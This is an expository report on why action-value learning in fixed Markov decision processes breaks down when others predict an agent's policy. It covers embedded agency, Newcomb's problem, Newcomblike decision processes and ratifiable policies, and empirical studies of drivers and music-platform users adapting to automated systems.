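# Why Learning Action Values in a Fixed Markov Decision Process Is Not Enough for Embedded Agents

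## What does value learning in a fixed Markov decision process assume?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards rather than from being shown the right action. It tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and shifts towards behaviour that brings larger rewards. Many of the best-known methods estimate how much reward each available action leads to and then pick the action with the highest estimate. The mathematics behind these methods assumes that the agent's surroundings turn actions into consequences in the same way regardless of how the agent usually acts.

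Some researchers in AI safety and decision theory argue that the standard picture of value learning in a fixed Markov decision process fails for an agent that is part of the world it acts in. Other people and programs can predict such an agent's behavior and adjust to it, and the agent is too small to hold a full model of a world that includes itself. On this view, the agent needs an explicit account of what it is choosing (one action or a whole way of behaving) and what it may treat as given while it chooses. Assessing this argument requires an exact statement of the standard picture.

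### The model and its values

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, then receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018), a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, describe the environment completely with one function, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching s′ with reward r when the agent takes action a in state s. Given s and a, earlier history does not change this probability. This is the Markov property, and Sutton and Barto treat it as a requirement that the state description include whatever in the past still matters for the future.

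One example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the robot searches on a low battery, it sometimes runs out of power, has to be rescued, and receives a reward of −3.

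A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, and so is choosing by coin toss every time. The agent aims to maximise the expected value of its return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0, only the next reward matters. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, also interprets the discount factor as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ.

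The action value, or Q-value, written Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. The action a can be any action available in s, including one that π would not choose.

### Why ranking actions one at a time is enough

An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Every finite MDP has one, and at least one of the optimal policies is deterministic, so the agent never needs to randomise. All optimal policies share the same action values, Q∗, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

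Q∗(s, a) = E( r + γ max_a′ Q∗(s′, a′) )

The expectation E is over the rewards and next states that p produces for s and a. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the best action in the next state. There is one such equation for each state-action pair, and for a finite MDP with γ below 1 the system has exactly one solution.

An agent that has Q∗ no longer needs to plan. In each state, it takes the action with the highest value. It doesn't need to know p or look ahead, because each value already accounts for the action's long-run consequences. A problem with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic policies but only 40 action values, so the agent has far fewer quantities to estimate than if it evaluated every policy separately.

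The policy improvement theorem explains why this shortcut is safe. If a policy π′ takes the action with the highest value Qπ in each state, then π′ is at least as good as π in every state. An agent that uses π′ for its first action and π afterwards has an expected return at least as high as under π, because it could have chosen the action π would have chosen. The same reasoning applies to the second action, the third, and so on, so following π′ for one more step never lowers the expected return. In the limit, the agent follows π′ throughout.

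Every step in that chain uses the same p. A different choice on the second move changes which states the agent visits, but not what each action would lead to in those states. If switching from π to π′ also changed p, the agent would have compared its actions using values for an environment that no longer exists after the switch, and the proof would fail at its first step.

### Learning the values from experience

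The agent usually does not know p, so it has to estimate action values from its experience. In this report, "value learning" means only this estimation, although AI safety researchers also use the phrase to mean learning what humans value.

The classic method is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), and after each step from s to s′ it makes one correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

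The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one-step sample of the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes. The agent chooses actions by a rule called ε-greedy. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random, so that it keeps gathering evidence about actions with low estimates.

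The simplest case is a bandit, a problem with a single state, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". With γ = 0 the update shrinks to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α × (r − Q(a)). Suppose lever A pays 4 on average and lever B pays 6, both with some noise. The agent starts with estimates of zero and uses α = 0.5. Its first five pulls might go like this:

| Pull | Lever | Reward | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
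|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 2.75 | 0 |
| 3 | B (random exploration) | 7 | 2.75 | 3.5 |
| 4 | B | 5 | 2.75 | 4.25 |
| 5 | B | 7 | 2.75 | 5.625 |

From the third pull on, B has the higher estimate and the agent keeps choosing it. The estimates are still rough (2.75 for a lever that gives a reward of 4), but they rank the levers correctly, which is all the agent needs to choose between them. With a constant α, the estimates would keep fluctuating. Murphy reports that Q-learning with a table provably converges to Q∗ if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

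On the third pull, the agent chose B by accident, when its habit was to pull A, and used the result to predict the reward it would get from pulling B habitually. That inference is sound here because B's reward averages 6 whether the agent pulls it once in a thousand tries or every time. Q-learning relies heavily on this. It can learn from steps that an older version of the policy produced, or from the logs of a different system, but such data are good evidence only if an action's reward does not depend on the policy that chose it.

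### What "fixed" means

Here, "fixed" means only that the function p does not change and that its only arguments are a state and an action. The policy therefore affects the agent's rewards only through the actions the agent actually takes and the states these lead to. A fixed environment can still be noisy or change from hour to hour, and the agent's actions can permanently transform it.

An environment that responds to the agent's past behaviour can still meet this condition. If a shopkeeper remembers which customers have cheated him and treats them accordingly, a modeller can include his memory in the state, and the result is again an MDP. The condition fails when someone's response depends on what the agent is disposed to do, beyond what the state records. For example, they may have read the agent's source code or studied many other machines that run it.

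Sutton and Barto write that solving the Bellman equation exactly relies on at least three assumptions that rarely hold in practice: accurate knowledge of the dynamics, enough computing power, and the Markov property. Backgammon, for example, has about 10²⁰ states, so an exact solution would have taken thousands of years on the computers of their day. Sutton and Barto also assume that the dynamics do not depend on the policy. This assumption is not on their list, but it is implicit in the notation p(s′, r | s, a), which they introduce earlier.

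### The agent as part of the world

An MDP also requires a boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and a person's muscles. The agent receives only states and rewards from the environment and sends back only actions. This boundary is probably uncontroversial for a program that sets temperatures in a vat of bacteria.

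Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, ask what happens to the line between agent and environment when the agent is itself part of the world. One of their two characters, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this type *dualistic*. Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across them. No computer could run AIXI, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

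Emmy, the other character, lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is an *embedded* agent, and four things set her apart from Alexei:

- She has no well-defined input and output channels.
- She is smaller than her environment.
- She can reason about herself and modify herself.
- She consists of the same sort of parts as everything around her.

The first of these means that Emmy cannot choose actions in the usual way. Picking the best action requires a function from actions to rewards. Emmy has no such function, and her decision is just another event in her world. The second means that she cannot store even one exact hypothesis about how her world works, let alone a large collection of them to test against experience.

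Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four as separate problems. A world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and copies make the channels harder to define. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, this raises the question of whether the first should reason as if its decision moved both of them. An agent that can think about itself as an object also has to expect that others can think about it. According to the web version of the essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, a sufficiently good model or simulation of the agent raises the same difficulty as an exact copy.

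The standard illustration of this difficulty is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed it in a 1969 essay. There are two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you came in, a predictor with an excellent record forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. The prediction is over, the boxes are closed, and you know all of this.

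Taking both boxes gives you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever the opaque box now contains. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the opaque box leave with $990,000 on average, while people who take both leave with $11,000. Philosophers still disagree about which of these considerations should decide the choice.

In this puzzle, a value learner has to assign a value to the action "take only the opaque box". Lever B had a value of 6, which did not depend on the agent's policy. But the average payoff of the opaque box depends on what the predictor expected, so if the predictor forecasts the agent's policy, the payoff depends on how often the agent takes one box.

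### Two strands of one argument

The first of two objections to relying on value learning in a fixed MDP is that others respond to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers don't know which it chose, careful driving may well do better. But if thousands of these cars are sold and all of them drive carefully, other drivers learn that the cars give way and start to cut them off, so trips take longer and some of the safety gain is lost. The morning experiment correctly measured how well each action did, but not how well a policy of always driving carefully would do. The paper generalises the MDP so that rewards and transitions can depend on the policy. It proves that if a value learner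 converges in such an environment, it converges to a policy whose actions are all best given that the agent is following it, which may not be the policy with the highest reward.

The second strand is that the true world lies outside the agent's models. The May 2026 workshop paper *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues) makes this point about Bayesian learners, which spread probability over a set of candidate environments and update on evidence. The strongest guarantees for such learners require the set to contain the true environment, or something very close to it. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no set that a computer could handle will include a complete description of it. A plain Q-learner keeps no candidate environments, so the problem affects it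 less directly, through the state. An agent much smaller than its world may be unable to record everything that matters for what happens next.

Aryal and colleagues state both strands together but prove neither anew, taking the first from Bell and colleagues and the second from earlier theoretical work. Either strand can hold without the other. An agent could model Newcomb's problem perfectly, and the prediction would still depend on its policy. The weather is too complex for any agent to model fully, but it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Both strands apply when an embedded agent faces a good predictor, which is among the hardest things for it to model because the predictor may be as complicated as the agent and contains a model of it.

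The two papers also propose different next steps. Bell and colleagues think most real situations depend only partly on the policy, and they expect practical algorithms to come from value learning, with additions that detect and correct its failures. Aryal and colleagues want agents to evaluate whole policies more directly.

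## How can rewards depend on an agent's policy and not only on its actions?

In Newcomb's problem, no single number can stand for the value of taking the opaque box, because its contents depend on how the agent is disposed to choose. Bell and colleagues deal with this by giving the environment one more input. Their Newcomblike decision process (NDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a discount factor γ, just as a finite MDP does. What changes is the pair of functions that turn actions into consequences:

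- T(s, a, π) gives the probability of each next state.
- R(s, a, π) gives the reward, which may be random but stays within fixed bounds.

Here π is the agent's whole policy, meaning its action probabilities in every state. An MDP is the special case in which T and R do not depend on π. Both functions are also defined for actions the policy never takes, so we can ask what reward an agent that never two-boxes would get if it did.

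Because a policy π specifies what the agent does in every state, what happens in one state can depend on what the agent would do in another. Suppose a lender decides in state A whether to give the agent money. In state B, the agent has the money and can repay it or keep it. If the agent starts in A and the lender can foresee its policy, a policy of repaying may be best. If the agent starts in B, keeping the money pays more. So, unlike in an MDP, the optimal policy can depend on where the agent starts.

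### The Newcomb bandit

Bell and colleagues turn Newcomb's problem into an NDP with one state and γ = 0. The opaque box is worth 10 when full, and the transparent box is worth 5. Let p be the probability that the agent's policy takes only the opaque box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p.

One-boxing then pays 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is 10p on average. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and 5 otherwise, which averages 5 + 10p. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of p. But the agent one-boxes with probability p and two-boxes the rest of the time, so the value of its policy is

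p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

and this is highest at p = 1, where the agent always one-boxes.

| p | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

If the agent raises p by 0.1, it loses 0.5 in expected reward because it leaves the transparent box behind more often, but it gains 1 because the opaque box is full more often. Comparing the two actions within a row of the table shows only the loss.

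The Bellman optimality equation fails here too. With one state and γ = 0, it requires the value of an optimal policy to equal the highest action value. The optimal policy is worth 10, but the highest action value under that policy is 15, for two-boxing. In general, a policy that one-boxes with probability p is worth 5 + 5p, and its highest action value is 5 + 10p, so the equation holds only for p = 0, which is the worst policy. Policy improvement also fails. An agent that always one-boxes and then switches to two-boxing, the action worth 15, gets 5 because the predictor responds to the new policy by leaving the box empty.

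### Small changes in the policy

Bell and colleagues work mainly with continuous NDPs, in which a small change in the action probabilities changes the chances of each reward and next state only slightly. A continuous NDP always has an optimal policy, but a discontinuous one may have none. Suppose a predictor can read p exactly and fills the box whenever p is above one half. An agent with p = 0.51 always finds the box full and also takes the transparent box almost half the time, for an average of 12.45. At p = 0.501 the average is 12.495. The average approaches 12.5 as p falls toward one half, but at p = 0.5 the box is empty and the average drops to 2.5, so no policy is optimal.

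Continuity is a reasonable assumption for predictors who estimate probabilities by sampling. A predictor may be unable to work out an agent's exact action probabilities from its code, but if it can run the code, it can count how often the agent picks each action. Suppose the predictor runs the agent three times and fills the box if the agent one-boxes in at least two of them. It then fills the box with probability 3p² − 2p³, which changes smoothly with p, and an optimal policy exists at p ≈ 0.91 with an expected reward of about 10.2. Any finite number of runs also gives a polynomial in p, whatever rule the predictor applies to the results. A predictor who runs the agent once and fills the box if it one-boxes does so with probability p, which gives the Newcomb bandit.

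### Predicting the action or the policy

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself and is right with some fixed probability. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary MDP, as long as the agent cannot randomise in a way the predictor fails to foresee. With the payoffs above and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing averages 9.9 and two-boxing 5.1. These averages do not depend on how often the agent chooses each option, so a value learner can estimate them and learns to one-box.

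The two versions lead to different results when the agent explores. Suppose an agent usually two-boxes but takes one box in 5% of rounds to gather evidence. If the predictor foresees each action, the opaque box is nearly always full when the agent takes one box and nearly always empty when it takes both. The agent's estimates approach 9.9 for one-boxing and 5.1 for two-boxing, so it switches to one-boxing. If the predictor knows only the 5% rate, the box is full in 5% of rounds, whichever action the agent takes. The estimates then approach 0.5 for one-boxing and 5.5 for two-boxing, so the agent keeps two-boxing.

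Classical reinforcement learning can therefore succeed on the original Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues proved that a value learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on one-boxing in their version, but their version has a different predictor.

An older experiment shows the first case. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined an underwater robot that has to decide whether to repair a leaking oil well. Repairing costs 2,000 if the prediction about the robot was right and 4,000 if it was wrong. Not repairing costs 3,000 if the prediction was right and 1,000 if it was wrong. Subtracting each cost from 4,000 and dividing by 200 gives 10, 0, 5 and 15, the payoffs of the Newcomb bandit.

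Meyer and colleagues trained an agent with SARSA for 10,000 rounds at each level of predictive accuracy and averaged the results over 50 runs. SARSA is closely related to Q-learning, but it updates towards the value of the next action the agent actually takes. At high accuracy the agent learned to repair, the counterpart of one-boxing, and at low accuracy it learned not to. Near 75%, where the two actions are equally good, it chose at random. The accuracy stayed fixed whatever the agent did, so the experiment did not test how SARSA behaves when the predictor responds to the agent's policy.

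Which version fits an AI system depends on what the predictor knows. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic, because a program can at least choose pseudo-randomly, and someone with its source code can predict the probabilities of its choices. But someone who also had the random seed, the number from which the program generates its "random" draws, could predict the action itself, and the problem would be an MDP again.

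### How others come to know a policy

A predictor that has the agent's code or neural network weights can inspect them. This could in principle reveal the full policy, but it is hard for a large network. Running a copy is easier, because the predictor can watch what the copy does without understanding why.

In the third route, people extrapolate from how the same system has behaved elsewhere, which requires no access to the agent. In Bell and colleagues' driving example, other drivers have read about a type of autonomous vehicle or dealt with other cars of that type. Unlike the shopkeeper who remembers which customers cheated him, a driver who meets a particular car for the first time has seen none of its past actions. The driver may still know well how it behaves, because the whole fleet runs the same software. Nothing the car does in that encounter can change what the driver already expected,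 but a different policy across the fleet would have changed those expectations.

This suggests a test for real-world evidence. An MDP can describe the situation if people respond only to what a system is doing in front of them, but an NDP is needed if they respond to expectations about the system that its actions so far in the encounter don't account for.

### Cautious cars on real roads

Some people say openly that they take advantage of a car's known behavior. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a driver who goes first at stop signs, even without the right of way, when the other car is a driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo, because she knows it will stop. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that people in San Francisco get in the way of Waymo cars and taunt them, relying on software that keeps the car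 still when a person is too close. In one incident in January 2026, a man punched at the windows for six minutes with three passengers inside, and the car drove off only once he had stepped far enough away.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) measured how much room drivers leave when they change lanes in front of another car. In 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo cars in traffic, there were 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo and 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. At matched speeds the gaps were still 7.51 and 9.25 metres, so traffic speed doesn't fully explain the difference. But gaps under 5 metres were less common ahead of the Waymo, where they made up 9.1% of cut-ins, compared with 14.4% ahead of human drivers.

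Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't contest the gap, or they may have come to see it as less of a risk because it brakes so reliably. Either way, they would be responding to the car's policy. But Alhuraish and colleagues also mention that the shorter gaps may be possible because the Waymo leaves more space ahead of it than human drivers do. Drivers would then be reacting to what the car is doing at that moment, which an MDP can handle. Researchers can't easily tell from traffic recordings which explanation is right.

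In a driving simulator experiment, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people responded significantly differently to automated cars that yielded, cars that did not, and cars that adapted to the driver (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*). This shows that the way a car drives affects the people around it, though they may have been responding to the movements they saw rather than to its policy.

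Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, come closer to isolating the effect of expectations. They start from the "freezing robot problem", in which a vehicle always yields, pedestrians learn this and step out every time, and the vehicle gets nowhere. They propose a policy that usually yields but has a small probability of not yielding, which makes stepping out slightly risky. Pedestrians cannot tell from a single crossing how likely the vehicle is to hold its course, so the deterrent works only if they have some idea of the policy.

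Soni and Fox asked 27 people to walk across the path of a real vehicle 20 times each. When the two were on course to collide, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The experiment does not measure how much the threat of a collision affected this result, because it had no comparison vehicle that always yielded and, for safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The three emergency stops may be more informative, because the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had deliberately tested the human operator, who could cut the power, and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. They were acting on what they expected to happen if they didn't give way.

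People respond to automated vehicles in different ways. In a virtual-reality experiment with 36 participants, *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) found that people jaywalked more often in front of automated vehicles. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022) found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver. Moderate and defensive drivers showed no such difference, although moderate drivers were more likely to behave aggressively towards the automated car. In the survey *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025), pedestrians were more cautious towards automated vehicles than towards ordinary ones in all but one scenario. A survey records only what people say they would do, but this result still counts against any simple rule that people take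 advantage of cautious machines.

By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars drive more assertively. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, says the company has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and that this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because overly passive cars become disruptive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) adds that passengers and other road users had complained of cars getting stuck, for example behind badly parked vehicles. A car can get stuck behind a parked van without anyone predicting its behaviour, so the change is only weak evidence that Waymo was responding to exploitation.

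### Listeners who train their algorithm

The clearest experimental evidence comes from recommendation systems, where a researcher can change what people believe about the policy without changing the recommendations. In NDP terms, the platform is the agent, each recommendation is an action, and the user's reaction provides the reward. On a music platform, that reaction may depend on the algorithm as well as the song. For example, a listener may ignore a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. Developers commonly assume that whether someone "likes" a song doesn't depend on the algorithm that chose it.

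*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with a custom-built music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each participant had two five-minute listening sessions, and the player picked the songs at random in both, so no group got better recommendations than another. Only the instructions varied. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half believed the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no new information.

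Participants who believed likes and dislikes mattered most used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations also added about 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3 quick skips per person, as if people were giving up some enjoyment now to teach the algorithm their tastes.

Cen and colleagues argue that hints in the instructions cannot fully explain how participants behaved, because the group told about listening time used likes less than the group given no new information, even though its instructions never mentioned likes. The evidence on listening time was weaker. The spread of listening times differed between the information groups in the expected direction, but not significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they adapt their behaviour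 to the algorithms they use in everyday life.

The experiment meets the test set out above, because the songs came from the same random process in every group and the responses still differed. But only the participants' beliefs about the algorithm varied. Outside the laboratory, a platform's rewards depend on its policy only to the extent that its users' beliefs change with the policy. Those beliefs may be out of date or wrong, but users can also spread them. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) studies users of platforms such as TikTok, X and YouTube who try to influence recommendations together, sometimes through large grassroots campaigns.

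In practice, a value learner may not be able to rely on old data. If users adapt to a platform's algorithm, their likes under the old algorithm may be a poor predictor of how they will react to the same songs under a new one.

### How NDPs differ from Stackelberg games

In game theory, a Stackelberg game has a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who observes it and picks the response that is best for the follower. A car company could be the leader, and the drivers around its cars could be the followers. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), one common model of recommendation has the algorithm as the leader and users as followers who do whatever is best for them at the moment. The paper instead treats users as the leaders and the algorithm as the follower.

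In an NDP, the environment can react to the policy in any way, so the responder need not have goals or pursue them well. Bell and colleagues consider this an advantage for modelling traffic, because most people probably do not reason rationally about rare disasters such as crashes, and they rely on simplified pictures of how an automated car behaves. The driving studies fit this view. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), every driver who noticed a difference in how the automated cars behaved responded to it, but in different ways. Some kept a larger distance or let the other car go first. A game-theoretic model could allow for several types of driver with different goals, but it would have to treat each response as the best one for some type of driver.

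If the predictor in the Newcomb bandit aims to forecast correctly as often as possible, it is not rational in the Stackelberg sense. Suppose the agent one-boxes 70% of the time. The bandit's predictor forecasts one-boxing in a random 70% of rounds and is right 58% of the time, whereas a predictor that always forecast one-boxing would be right 70% of the time. A predictor that maximised accuracy would therefore fill the box whenever p was above one half, which is the discontinuous case described earlier. Game theorists often assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers. Under that assumption, the box would also be full at p = 0.5, and the agent's best policy would be to one-box exactly half the time, for an average of 12.5. Always one-boxing is therefore not optimal against every predictor that responds to the policy, although it is optimal in the Newcomb bandit.

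If a follower's goals are known, a Stackelberg model predicts the follower's response to a policy that nobody has tried yet. An NDP is more flexible, but it doesn't predict that response without further assumptions. A company that wants to know how drivers would treat a more assertive car therefore has to deploy one or supply its own theory of how drivers react.

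## Where does a value learner end up when its policy is predicted?

A value learner repeatedly tries a policy, observes the rewards and adjusts, without having to work out in advance how its environment will respond. In an NDP, each adjustment also changes the rewards that the agent is trying to estimate, so it might never settle on a policy, or might settle on a bad one. Bell and colleagues worked out which policies such a learner can settle on, and found environments in which it never settles.

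The learners in the paper have a table of action values and a rule that turns those values into action probabilities. One rule is ε-greedy, with ε shrinking towards zero so that the agent explores less and less. Another is softmax, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where β is the temperature. If two actions have estimated values of 5 and 10, a softmax agent picks the better one about 2.7 times as often as the worse one at β = 5, and about 148 times as often at β = 1. "Cooling" means lowering β as learning goes on.

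### Ratifiable policies

A policy is *strongly ratifiable* if, in each state, every action it takes with positive probability has the highest action value when the agent follows that policy. It is *weakly ratifiable* if the actions it takes in each state all have equal values. Weak ratifiability puts no condition on actions the policy never takes, so every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable. In the Newcomb bandit, two-boxing is worth 5 more than one-boxing at every p, so always two-boxing is the only strongly ratifiable policy, although always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable.

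The name comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in philosophical decision theory which holds, very roughly, that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects have the highest expected value given that decision. Philosophers often use ideas about causation to separate the decision from the act. In an NDP, the policy is the decision and the action drawn from it is the act. Whether agents *ought* to choose ratifiable policies is a separate question from whether learners end up with them.

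The central result, Theorem 2 of the paper, has two conditions:

- **Greedy in the limit.** The probability that the agent takes an action whose estimated value is clearly below the highest estimate tends to zero.
- **Accurate in the limit.** If the policy converges, the estimates converge to the true action values under the final policy, including the values of actions the agent has almost stopped taking.

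If both hold and the policy converges, the final policy is strongly ratifiable in every state that the agent visits infinitely often. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the policy converges to π∞, and some action b is worse than the best action by an amount δ when the agent follows π∞.
2. Because the estimates become accurate, the estimate for b eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest one.
3. Because the agent becomes greedy, the probability that it takes b tends to zero.
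4. So π∞ never takes b. The same holds for every other inferior action, which leaves only the best ones.

Bell and colleagues proved that the accuracy condition holds in continuous NDPs for agents that store their values in a table and learn with Q-learning, SARSA or Expected SARSA, as long as they keep trying every action and their learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. Continuity matters because an environment that responds smoothly to the policy barely changes once the policy has nearly settled. The agent is then learning in something very close to an ordinary MDP, and rewards from earlier policies gradually lose their influence on its estimates.

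### From p = 0.5 to two-boxing

Suppose a learner in the Newcomb bandit starts at p = 0.5 and stays there long enough to learn the true values, 5 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing. It then switches to two-boxing and takes one box only when it explores, say in 10% of rounds. The true values fall to 1 and 6. When exploration drops to 1%, they fall to 0.1 and 5.1.

Two-boxing always has the higher value, so comparing the two actions never gives the agent a reason to one-box more often. Meanwhile, the agent's average reward falls from 7.5 to 5.5 and then to 5.05, approaching 5, half of what it would earn by always one-boxing. The agent's reward history shows this decline, but a value learner compares its actions with each other, not its current policy with its previous one.

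Less exploration can lead to a better result. An agent that one-boxes from the first round and never tries anything else gets 10 every time. This is luck, since it would have kept taking both boxes if it had started that way. Theorem 5 covers learners of this kind, whose estimates need only be accurate for actions they keep taking. It guarantees only that a policy they converge to is weakly ratifiable.

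In some NDPs the optimal policy isn't even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example with two actions, A and B, where p is the probability of taking A. B gives a reward of −100(p − ½)², and A always gives 1 more. The best policy takes A 50.5% of the time and gets an average reward of about 0.5. But A is better than B at every p, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take A, which gets −24. Increasing the 100 increases the loss without limit.

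### Why a ratifiable policy always exists

Every continuous NDP has at least one strongly ratifiable policy. To prove this, Bell and colleagues take any policy π and hold the environment's response to π fixed. The result is an ordinary MDP, which has one or more optimal policies. A policy that is optimal in the MDP built from it is strongly ratifiable, so they need to show that such a policy exists.

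The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which applies to a rule that assigns a set of points to each point of a closed, bounded, convex region. Here the region is the space of policies, and the rule assigns to each policy π the set of policies that are optimal when the environment is frozen at π. The theorem guarantees that some policy belongs to its own set if three conditions hold. First, the sets must be non-empty, which holds because every finite MDP has an optimal policy. Second, they must be convex, which holds because an agent can mix equally good actions without losing value. Third, if a sequence of policies approaches π, and policies from their assigned sets approach some λ, then λ must be in the set assigned to π. This follows from the continuity of the NDP.

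With two actions and one state, we can draw this on a square, with the current p along the bottom and the best p in reply up the side. The graph of best replies is continuous from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the best reply to p is p itself. In the Newcomb bandit, the best reply is always 0, so they meet at p = 0.

Ratifiable policies can also be optimal, as in Death in Damascus, a problem that the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1976. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted your policy and already decided which city to visit, and you die if you are both in the same city. In the NDP version, Death goes to each city with the same probability as you do, and surviving gives a reward of 10. If you stay in Damascus with probability q, staying is worth 10(1 − q) and fleeing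 is worth 10q. These are equal only at q = ½, where both are worth 5, so tossing a fair coin is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the only optimal one, since the expected reward is 20q(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½ and falls to 0 if you always go to the same city.

Without continuity, a ratifiable policy may not exist. Suppose Death always goes to the city you are more likely to be in, and to Damascus if they are equally likely. If the probability q that you stay in Damascus is at least one half, only fleeing avoids Death, so a ratifiable policy would need q = 0. If q is below one half, only staying avoids Death, so it would need q = 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no policy is ratifiable.

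### Settling on the worse of several policies

An NDP can also have several ratifiable policies. In the Coordination Game, two players each choose a or b. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. Suppose the other player draws its action from the same policy as the agent, as a copy of the agent would. If p is the probability of a, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. Three policies are strongly ratifiable:

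| Policy | Value of a | Value of b | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Theorem 2 does not determine which of these a learner reaches. The agent shifts towards a when p is above one third, because a then looks better, and towards b when p is below one third. A learner that starts with an even mix will probably end up at the best policy, but one that starts at p = 0.2 will probably end up always choosing b and getting half the reward. Once there, it cannot discover its mistake by exploring. If it tries a in 1% of rounds, the copy also chooses a in only 1% of rounds, so the average reward for a is 0.02.

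The mixed policy has the lowest value of any policy in this game. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because any small deviation makes one action look better and pushes the learner further away.

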